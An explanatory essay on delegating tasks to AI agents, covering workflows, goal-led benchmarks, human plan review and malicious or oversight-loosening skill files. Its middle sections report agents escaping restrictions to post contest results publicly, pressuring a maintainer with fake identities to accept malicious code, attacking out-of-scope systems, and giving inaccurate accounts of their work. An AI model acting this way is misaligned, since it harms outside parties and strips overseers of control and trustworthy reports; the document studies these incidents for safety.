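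The Bun port shows that agents can carry out a novel task by predefined procedure. This was practical because the job repeated the same steps across many files. If a workflow takes five hours to write and test, and saves ten minutes of supervision per file, it recovers the time spent on it after 30 files, and Bun had 1,448. The water-bottle shop gains nothing by writing a workflow for one refund to a dead customer's executor, unless it expects more of them. When models can write workflows with little effort, the decision to write one should depend on how often a step will recur, across many jobs or within one.

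Sumner's method also changes what a reviewer does. Nobody could carefully read more than a million new lines in 11 days, so although Sumner read many of them, he mainly checked that the reviewing agents caught discrepancies and followed the guide. This worked partly because Bun, unlike most projects, already had a test suite with over a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it didn't depend on the language he was replacing.

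The account doesn't show how much the workflows contributed. No one repeated the port with a single agent given the same guide, tests and budget, or with the reviewing agents removed. Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is a guess, and he doesn't count his own hours of supervision. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model.

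The reviewing agents caught some serious bugs, but there is no count of how many they missed. Most of the known regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the line that updated a list was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so those builds skipped the update. The translator and its two reviewers were all Claude, and they may all have missed the bug for the same reason. A simple test would be to replace one reviewer with a model from another company and count the extra bugs it finds.

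## Agents given a goal and freedom over the means

Sumner could write workflows for the Bun port because the same loop of steps would work on 1,448 files. Nobody can write a workflow for solving an unsolved mathematical problem, since anyone who knew the steps would already have the solution. A person who wants an agent's help with such a problem can only state the goal and let the agent look for a way to reach it.

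### Problems with no known method

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 problems of this kind, all unsolved in August 2026. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, posed or studied them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose these 68 because he thought them both significant and difficult. The agent had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. It had $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem.

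A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Four other models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, solved none. Epoch AI also let Astra try again with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
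| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra succeeded in all ten attempts on the first two problems, but in only four of ten on the other three. All 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. Anyone who delegates an open problem has to pay for the failures too. Together, the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved.

Two in 68 is a poor success rate, but there was no procedure with a better rate to use instead. Epoch AI didn't test general advice, such as looking for small counterexamples first, and some of it might have helped. But the useful step may be one that nobody would have prescribed. Quanta Magazine reports that one AI solution to an Erdős problem drew on a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to that problem before. A procedure based on what had already worked would have left that branch out.

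Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. That figure includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. It can't be compared with Astra's two because it isn't a score for any one model.

Freedom over the means did little harm in this test, partly because the goal was unambiguous. A separate program accepted a proof only if it proved the exact statement, and how the agent found a proof does not affect its validity. Epoch AI also limited the agent's permissions. The agent could run any command, but only on a machine that had no network access and held an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

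### Long tasks

Some jobs have known methods but take so many steps that writing them all down would be impractical. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on long tasks by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

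By definition, a model fails half the tasks at its horizon, so a manager can't hand over two days' work and count on getting it back finished. Each task used to measure the horizon also needs a human completion time, so a long horizon is evidence that an agent can carry out lengthy work of a kind people can already do. It is much weaker evidence that an agent can solve problems like Erdős's.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, sees a similar trend in its own narrow set of cybersecurity tasks, where the length of task that models can complete has been doubling every few months. A more recent AISI test is closer to pure goal delegation. As Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports, agents had to gain administrative control of part of a simulated company's network. They received this objective and nothing else, and AISI hadn't planted a route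 for them to find. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. (These are hours of the model's own work, so they aren't time horizons.)

The result shows that agents free to choose their methods can reach consistent outcomes on a hard task, but it doesn't show that they take the same path each time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

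### A contest entry in the wrong place

The persistence that lets an agent solve such problems can also lead it to break limits set for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture. In one test, OpenAI asked it to improve its method in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way around restrictions that should have blocked outside access, then submitted the results to the contest's public GitHub page.

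OpenAI noticed because only a few people were using the model and the company was monitoring that use. It closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the idea and built on it. Earlier models in the same position had given up on the submission.

This happened partly because the model followed a written procedure, the contest's instructions to submit through GitHub, instead of OpenAI's narrower instruction. A skill with the instruction "post only to Slack" would have been one more text for the model to weigh against the contest's rules. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which is a problem for any advisory procedure that the agent reads only at the start.

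OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole and can pause it. The company argues that checking single actions isn't enough because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

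### AISI's incident and its simulation

AISI had a more serious case in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff discovered it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped every run within an hour.

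AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but OpenAI notes that it didn't specify how agents could use the open internet. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to conclude that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

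Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The runs weren't independent, because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort and some agents picked up accounts and messages that earlier ones had left behind. The rate of about one run in five therefore can't be taken as the model's chance of doing the same elsewhere.

AISI later measured similar behaviour in a simulation that touched no live systems, again with filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. Help Net Security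 gives no rate for the rewritten instructions, so the clearer rule may have greatly reduced the attacks, but it didn't reliably prevent them.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A procedure that required it to ask before acting would have led to the same exchange, because an approval step protects people only if someone who can refuse is there to answer.

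The models may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, since an average over many tests can improve while behaviour in one kind of situation gets worse. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

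### A shelved release

In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that, in internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking the user or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Neither report states how often any of this happened.

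The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Jain, as reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Someone who delegates by goal needs an agent that keeps trying when its first approach fails, so this conflict affects goal delegation more than it affects a workflow that stops at the first unexpected result.

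GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that the model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely, but that is not evidence that it asks before exceeding its authority. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems after another incident, and resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access.

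### Fixing steps and limiting permissions

A play sets out what an agent should do and in what order, while permissions determine what it can do at all. A manager can therefore combine an open goal with tight permissions, as Epoch AI did, and get the protection that permissions give without a play.

Suppose the water-bottle shop gives its agent the goal "Settle this request fairly" and a payment tool that refuses any refund above $50 or to a new card. The agent can discuss the dead customer's order with her executor in whatever way seems best. If it handles n requests and makes at most one refund on each, the most it can pay out wrongly is

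worst loss = n × $50

or $5,000 on 100 requests, whatever path it takes. An advisory procedure gives no such ceiling. An enforced procedure gives one only if its payment step has a limit too.

The ceiling doesn't require the agent to take any particular step, though. The agent could still refund the right card without checking who is writing. The shop could set the payment tool to block refunds until an identity check has succeeded. The permission would then also enforce a small procedure, since it would fix the order of two steps and leave the rest to the agent.

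Permissions can also be too coarse. AISI's agents needed the internet for tools, and the same connection let them approach strangers. AISI's remedy is finer control over network access and monitoring during the run. It concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." Prescribing the agents' steps would have defeated the purpose, because AISI wanted to know whether they could find their own way to the goal.

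Some of the safety that people credit to workflows probably comes from permissions. In Larson's workflow for security alerts, the script dropped the low-priority ones before the agent saw them, so the agent couldn't pass them on. The script fixed an order of steps, but it also restricted what the agent had access to. The table shows why the two are hard to separate:

| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
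|---|---|---|
| Open goal | AISI's July test | The Erdős problems |
| Enforced steps | A script that gives a model an open command line for one step | A script that asks a model only for text |

AISI's July test differs from a typical workflow in both respects, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. A fair experiment would run one model on the same tasks in all four conditions and count successes and out-of-scope actions in each. None of the incidents has a matched run in which the agent had a procedure instead of a goal. The step-delivery experiment by Schabert and Peters isolated the effect of enforcing an order, but it used routine decisions and measured whether agents did the prescribed work, not whether they exceeded their authority. The incidents also became public because something went wrong, and nobody has reported how many ordinary goal-led runs stayed within bounds.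 We therefore can't use the incidents to estimate how often agents exceed their authority in everyday use.

They do show how permission limits fail. Anthropic describes four incidents in cybersecurity tests, again without the usual safeguards, in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, and Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. In Mint's account of the incident behind OpenAI's pause, an agent in a training run on 20 September reached a public chatbot although it should have been working offline. In each of these cases, the software allowed more than its operators intended:

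| Case | What the operators intended | What the software allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contest entry | No outside access | A way out that the agent found in an hour |
| AISI's July test | Attacks on the simulated network only | Open internet access |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No internet access | Open internet access, by mistake |
| OpenAI's September training run | No internet access | A gap in the network restrictions |

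A limit stated only in the prompt is advisory, like a skill, even if it is worded as a fact about the machine. The shop can test its payment tool by trying to send $51 to a stranger's card. A sandbox is harder to test, because an agent may search for hours for a way out, and a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. Monitoring can catch what gets through, but somebody has to act on the alert. In September the alert came after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

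## How people supervise agents that show a plan

In OpenAI's September incident, the alert came only after the agent had got out. An agent that shows its plan first lets a person object before it acts. A written procedure also allows this, and an agent that follows it the same way each time should be easier to supervise. But that consistency helps only a supervisor who knows the procedure. A manager who has never read the shop's return procedure won't notice when the agent skips a step.

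Showing a plan could help a supervisor feel more in control, predict the agent's next step more accurately, or catch more of its mistakes. Each benefit needs its own evidence, since a supervisor could feel in control while approving an error.

### Six errands and an editable plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people from an online panel use an agent for six everyday errands. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time, and the errands were simulated, so no real money moved.

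For each errand, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action, such as creating an alarm. The researchers chose the errands so that three of the initial plans were sound and three were flawed. They divided the participants into four groups. The first could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The second had to accept the plan but checked each action, and could approve it, send the agent a comment or specify a different one. The third did both, and the fourth did neither.

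Everyone had to say whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers, who rated each plan from 1 to 5, counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating:

calibrated trust = (sound plans trusted + flawed plans distrusted) / all plans

The average was 50 or 51 percent in all four groups. Someone who trusted all six initial plans would also score 50 percent, and participants came close to doing that. These are the results for the group that could change nothing:

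| Errand | Plan's rating | People who trusted the plan (%) | Runs with a correct result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89 | 0 |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 79 | 78 |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90 | 44 |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94 | 95 |
| Book flights | 5 | 87 | 98 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81 | 6 |

On average, they trusted 87 percent of the sound plans and 86 percent of the flawed ones. If a share s of plans is sound, and people approve a share a of the sound plans and b of the flawed ones, the chance that an approved plan is sound is

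s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

If half the plans are sound, an approved plan has just over a 50 percent chance of being sound, so a person's approval is almost no evidence that it is. If people had approved only 20 percent of the flawed plans, that chance would be 81 percent.

A weakness of the measure is that it compares trust with the plan's rating, not with the result. People who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated even though it usually worked, while those who trusted the Japan plan counted as calibrated even though nearly every run failed. But people don't look much better calibrated when judged by results, since between 79 and 94 percent trusted each plan while the success rates ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

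### Why a flawed plan can look right

The currency errand required two exchanges. The plan put both in one step, but the agent took only one action per step, so it made only one exchange. A person who compared the plan with the request would have found both exchanges in each. To see the problem, they had to remember the agent's limit of one action per step, which wasn't stated in the plan.

The Japan trip, by contrast, had a sound plan, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so reviewing the plan couldn't have caught the error. Across all groups, about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan still went wrong, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

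He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans were plausible. All the plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't vary how plausible the plans looked. A direct test would put the same error in a tidy plan and a clumsy one. Participants may also have skimmed the plans, since each good plan or correct result earned them a bonus of only five pence.

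People reason in a similar way when they check finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web agent, each with twelve employees of a technology company. The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's runs. Participants recognised wrong answers in 9 of 23 cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a short text linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative.

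A checklist gives the reviewer something more specific to test. "The refund went to the card that paid for the bottle" is easier to check than "Process the refund". But the checklist's usefulness depends on the information in it. In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record of the run, and accuracy barely changed, at 77 percent with the new display and 73 percent without it. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. The display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the ticks may have added to the false confidence.

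### What people changed when they could

In the errands experiment, involvement made no reliable difference to the average success rate:

| | Agent acted alone (% correct) | Person checked each action (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Person couldn't edit the plan | 54 | 53 |
| Person could edit the plan | 47 | 56 |

These averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Editing raised success on the currency errand from zero to 10 percent in one group and 13 percent in the other. On the alarms, where the original plan was already correct, editing lowered success from 95 to 75 percent when the agent acted alone, and from 89 to 82 percent when people also checked its actions. The edits lowered the ratings of all three sound plans. Participants deleted steps 394 times and split them only 126 times, although the currency plan needed a step to be split.

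He et al. conclude that checking actions brings more consistent benefits than editing plans. The evidence is thin, because checking clearly helped on only one errand, the Japan trip. When people couldn't edit the plan for that trip, checking raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent.

A better model should write fewer flawed plans, so people will have fewer plans to repair and more sound ones that they could spoil by editing. Suppose 95 of 100 plans are sound, and editing repairs half of the flawed plans but spoils 3 percent of the sound ones. Editing would then repair 2.5 plans and spoil 2.85. A team with such an agent might do better to let people ask questions about a plan but require a reason for any change.

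### Feeling in control

There is better evidence that plan review makes people like working with an agent. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build spreadsheets using Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without a "Plan Mode". In Plan Mode, the agent asks clarifying questions and then proposes up to seven one-sentence steps. The user can edit these steps or run only some of them, and the agent can't change the workbook until the user starts the plan.

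Participants rated Plan Mode higher for collaboration and creative support, and made fewer rounds of corrections, but their finished workbooks were about as good with or without it. Kumar and colleagues credit most of the benefit to features such as the clarifying questions, so people might like a plan without questions less. Kumar and colleagues work for Microsoft, which has since released Plan Mode in Excel.

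The twenty pilots who tried a Playbook interface also liked being able to follow the automated co-pilot's work on the screen. In the errands experiment, by contrast, people who edited plans or checked actions reported a heavier mental load and less confidence, and they trusted the agent no more than the others did. The tasks may explain the difference. The spreadsheet tasks were open-ended, so planning could help people decide what they wanted, while the errands had fixed requests, which left people to look for faults.

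Supervision can be tiring even when an agent saves work overall. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, reports this for most of its participants. It also found that only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did.

### Catching mistakes

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a visible path helps people find errors. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed finished runs that contained mistakes, some made by the agent and some already in the prompt. A program called Trace2Flow turned a run's log into a graph of its steps. With the graph, people understood the run better and found more errors than in a prompt-only condition. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence.

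In that study, the agent chose its own steps, and the graph only described them afterwards. A shop could give its reviewers a similar readable record of the agent's steps without prescribing them in advance, but this wouldn't let the reviewers stop a wrong payment before it happened. Flowcharts did poorly in the web-agent study, but they were compared there with other summaries of the run. The two results are compatible because a graph can be better than a prompt alone and still worse than a checklist.

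People's own confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote Python programs with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A survey in which users feel sure of their oversight is therefore weak evidence that they catch mistakes. The study didn't involve plans, so it doesn't show whether a plan would have helped.

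A recent failure may make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, it would support the Playbook developers' worry that operators grow complacent about a dependable play.

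### Delegating tasks and goals at sea

To help design control systems for fleets of uncrewed naval boats, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, drew up three ways of dividing decisions between an operator and software:

- **Uniform task delegation:** The software proposes and ranks tasks, and the operator selects one. If she doesn't choose in time, the software goes ahead with its own proposal.
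- **Uniform goal delegation:** The operator sets goals. The software works out the tasks, starts the best one and informs her, and she can intervene only after it has begun.
- **Mixed delegation:** The software gathers and interprets information mostly by itself, then ranks possible actions and explains them. The operator can overrule its ranking. Safety-critical actions wait for her approval, while routine manoeuvres can run automatically.

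Two naval experts tried interfaces for the first two patterns in a scenario that escalated from calm to an acute threat. The patterns had strengths in different situations, and neither was clearly better. The researchers then designed the mixed pattern, and two other experts evaluated it.

Van Tuijn and colleagues state in their summary that the evaluation confirmed that the mixed pattern best reflects real operations, but they concede in their conclusion that its claimed benefits still need testing. The conclusion is more reliable because the evaluation had limits. Experts can point out that a design hides information they need or conflicts with the rules they work under, but four opinions can't show how often operators would approve a wrong action. The experts who judged the mixed pattern also weren't the ones who had compared the other two patterns.

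The study also contains little about plays. Its framework includes a level called "play delegation", at which the software picks from prewritten plays and the operator has a limited time to veto the choice, but the researchers built no pattern for it.

In the mode for safety-critical actions, the software may act when a visible countdown expires, even if the operator hasn't answered. It would then do the same thing whether she agreed or was too busy to look, so this rule would particularly benefit from a trial.

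### An experiment on prediction

There appears to be no published study in which people delegate the same tasks both by naming a skill and by free instruction, then predict the agent's next action. Participants in the errands experiment reported how understandable and predictable the agent seemed, and their involvement made no significant difference to their answers. But these were opinions rather than tests of whether participants could predict the agent's actions, and no group had an agent without a plan for comparison.

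*SkillDroid* (2026), which turns an agent's successful runs into reusable skills, argues that the main benefit for users is that repeated tasks run more predictably. But the same instruction can lead to an exact replay, a replay with one step improvised, or a new attempt. The paper recommends telling users which of these is happening so they know when to expect the usual steps.

The comparison is practical, since *ALLOY* (2025) has already had people complete tasks both with workflows they built by hand and with free prompts. To measure prediction, researchers could pause each run at a random point, ask the participant to choose the agent's next action from a list, and compare her score with that of a simple rule that always picks the most common next action. Suppose the rule is right 90 percent of the time with a skill and 40 percent with free instruction, while a person is right 60 percent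 of the time with the skill and 55 percent with free instruction. The skill would have made the agent far more regular but improved the person's score by only five points.

The researchers should also plant errors in some runs and count how often people catch them. They should count how often people reject correct actions too, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. Some runs should involve cases the skill doesn't fit, because a supervisor who has learned to predict the shop's usual return may approve the same steps for the dead customer's executor.

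## Reviewing skill files before they run

A reviewer who reads an agent's skill file before it runs can take as long as she likes, while someone watching the agent work may have only seconds to object before it acts. Any mistake she corrects in the file also stays corrected in later runs. But the review helps only if she can find the faults by reading and the agent then does what the file says.

### What the file doesn't settle

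A reviewer can read all five steps and the rules for gifts in the shop's return skill. She can run refund_sum.py on old orders and compare the sums. She can also see in the version history who changed the refund period from 30 days to 300, and ask the skill's named owner about it.

A skill file doesn't show what the agent is able to do. In *Build once, run on any agent*, a guide on GitHub's blog, Griffiths (2026) describes skills as files that teams can review and reuse, while tools and permissions stay specific to the host, the product that runs the agent. GitHub (2026) lists six hosts where its installer can put the same skill. The instruction "Wait for a yes, then pay" carries little risk in a host whose payment tool has a $50 limit, but much more in one with access to the shop's bank account.

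The reviewer also can't be sure that the model will read the skill. *Skills*, documentation from the database company ClickHouse, lists three ways to load one: the user picks it, the model picks it from its description, or the host includes it on every turn. Only the second leaves the decision to the model. The agents in SkillsBench worked that way, and in more than a quarter of runs they opened none of the task's skills. An agent that does load the skill can still skip a step. The reviewer can therefore establish what the agent will be told if it opens the file, but needs the host's settings and the log to determine whether the agent loads the skill and follows its steps.

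### How many published skills are unsafe

Anyone can publish a skill, so a company that installs one may be giving its agent a stranger's instructions. Surveys from early 2026 differ widely on how often those instructions are unsafe, mainly because they counted different things.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, used pattern rules and a language model to look for vulnerabilities of any kind, including careless code such as a script that installs other software without specifying a version. Several of the same researchers then looked only for deliberate abuse in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They picked out 4,287 suspicious skills, ran them in sealed containers with fake passwords, and had two people review the 762 that behaved suspiciously. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scanner that its developers ran on seven registries,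 checking every alert by hand.

| Survey | Skills | What it counted | Share of skills (%) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any vulnerability, deliberate or careless | 26.1 | 8 of 60 alerts in a test on 200 skills |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour that two reviewers confirmed | 0.16 | 605 of the 762 skills reviewed |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | Malicious content that reviewers confirmed | 0.27 | 220 of 620 alerts |

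The 26 percent figure is a poor estimate of how many skills are malicious. Even the 5.2 percent with a high-severity pattern included some legitimate security tools, which must perform dangerous operations.

The two low figures are more likely to be too low than too high. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran the skills for at most a minute. When they rechecked a sample of 413 candidates they hadn't confirmed, 1.9 percent were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more beyond the 157 they found. Another 93 percent of the sample contained code that waits for some condition the test never met, and they don't report how much of it was harmful.

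An average also hides large differences between sources. One publisher was behind 54 percent of the 157 malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The *MalSkills* survey confirmed 230 malicious skills among about 38,000 entries from ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, but only seven among about 31,000 from Skills.sh. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most were familiar attacks on software suppliers, adapted to skills.

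Of the 632 faults in the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, 84 percent were in SKILL.md, which reviewers can read without knowing how to program. Under 9 percent were in scripts, so someone who checks only the code will miss most of the faults. Reading the public description isn't enough either, because 73 percent of the skills did something that nobody could have inferred from it.

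### Scanners and false alarms

Nobody can read every published skill, so registries rely on automatic scanners. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of skills a scanner rejected ranged from 3.8 to 41.9 percent. Five scanners also examined one set of 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, and all five flagged 33.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) finds that scanners disagree partly because they inspect different things. An alert from one of them often means that a skill could do a lot of damage if something went wrong, which is useful to know but isn't evidence of abuse. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports on a library in which 11 skills had a critical alert. Eight of these name their own access key in the file's header, which the maintainers recognise as a common cause of false alarms. The maintainers tell users to read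 a skill before trusting it.

False alarms pile up because malicious skills are rare. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, c the share of those that a scanner catches, and f the share of harmless skills it wrongly reports, then

share of alerts that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

*MalSkills* tested a scanner from Cisco on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills. The scanner caught 96 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 23 percent of the harmless ones. If three in 1,000 published skills are malicious, only about one in 80 of its alerts would be right. This estimate is rough because a scanner can do better on ordinary skills than on a test set. The paper's own tool wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless skills in the test, but 65 percent of its alerts in the registries were right, far more than the same calculation would predict.

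Checking whether a skill fits the GitHub project it came from removes many scanner alerts. Holzbauer and colleagues did this for 2,887 cases in which two scanners had reported a skill, and only 15 (0.52 percent) still looked suspicious. The others aren't necessarily safe, because an attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two people reviewed 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them harmless, but that is a small sample. The check also left out ClawHub, where *MalSkills* found most of its malicious skills.

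Scanners also miss many skills that need a closer look, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two reviewers judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The registry's three scanners caught between 22 and 61 percent of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. An estimated 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed one. "Needs a closer look" is a much wider category than "malicious", and the sample came from only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover.

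There is little sign that people review skill files themselves. Of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June, 78 percent had neither a star nor a comment. Nearly all named an owner, so a user can much more easily find out who published a skill than whether anybody has read it.

### Lines that tell the agent not to ask

A skill can weaken supervision without containing an attack. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million English-language skills for lines that reduce human control, such as instructions to proceed without approval, skip a safeguard or leave something out of a report. About one skill in 17 had such a line, and nearly three times as many had a line that adds control. These are estimates from a classifier that finds 61 percent of the lines that reduce control and is correct for 70 percent of the lines it flags.

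Most people who write such lines probably just want the work to run without interruptions. The lines matter because some checks, such as "Wait for a yes, then pay", are only advisory. If the shop installed a second skill for busy periods that said "complete refunds without confirming", the agent might stop asking customers, and the payment tool would still issue the refunds. About 70 percent of the loosening lines Sanko and Tian labelled by hand applied unconditionally, as this one does.

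Skill files have to be read in context, because a line such as "Push without confirmation" is permission under the heading "Workflow" and a prohibition under the heading "Never". In a test, the better of two scanners, using a language model, caught 46 percent of the lines that loosen human control, and 23 percent of its alerts were on lines that protect the user. When Sanko and Tian gave the same model their own detailed questions about human control, it caught 61 percent, with far fewer false alarms. As with the checklist in the web-agent study, specific questions worked better than a general search for danger.

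A reviewer with little time could start with the skills that run commands, install software or use administrator rights. These had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a line that loosens oversight, compared with other skills that had as much content about oversight, and they didn't have more protective lines to offset this.

### One review for thousands of runs

The expert reviewers in *Agent Skills in the Wild* spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. If a skill runs 10,000 times, a half-hour review works out to less than a fifth of a second per run, but no shop could spend half an hour checking every sentence its manager types to an agent.

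Reusing a skill also repeats any mistake in it. Suppose that 2 percent of instructions contain a serious mistake, whether the manager types them for one refund or writes them into a skill. If he types a new instruction for each of 10,000 refunds, about 200 will go wrong, scattered through the year. If he writes one skill, there is a 98 percent chance that none will go wrong in this way and a 2 percent chance that all of them will. The average is 200 in both cases. A review that catches half of all mistakes lowers the skill's average to 100, but all 10,000 refunds could still go wrong unless someone checks the first few runs and stops the rest if there is a mistake.

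The invented error rate is the same for both, but the true rates may differ. The surveys cover only published skills. A manager who types his own instruction at least knows what he meant by it, and no stranger has had a chance to tamper with it.

Among published skills, a few widely copied ones spread many of the faults. Sanko and Tian sorted near-identical skills into families and found that, among families with lines that loosen oversight, 2.4 percent accounted for half of all copies. Of the edited versions, 93 percent kept the original's oversight instructions. Correcting a few widely copied skills could therefore help many users, if they update their copies.

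A review covers only the version the reviewer read, so updating a skill carries its own risk. When oversight instructions did change, it was usually because the original author released a new version, and some new versions dropped an instruction to ask the user before moving on. Holzbauer and colleagues also found 121 skills in two marketplaces that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. A stranger could have taken over those projects and changed their contents while keeping the same address.

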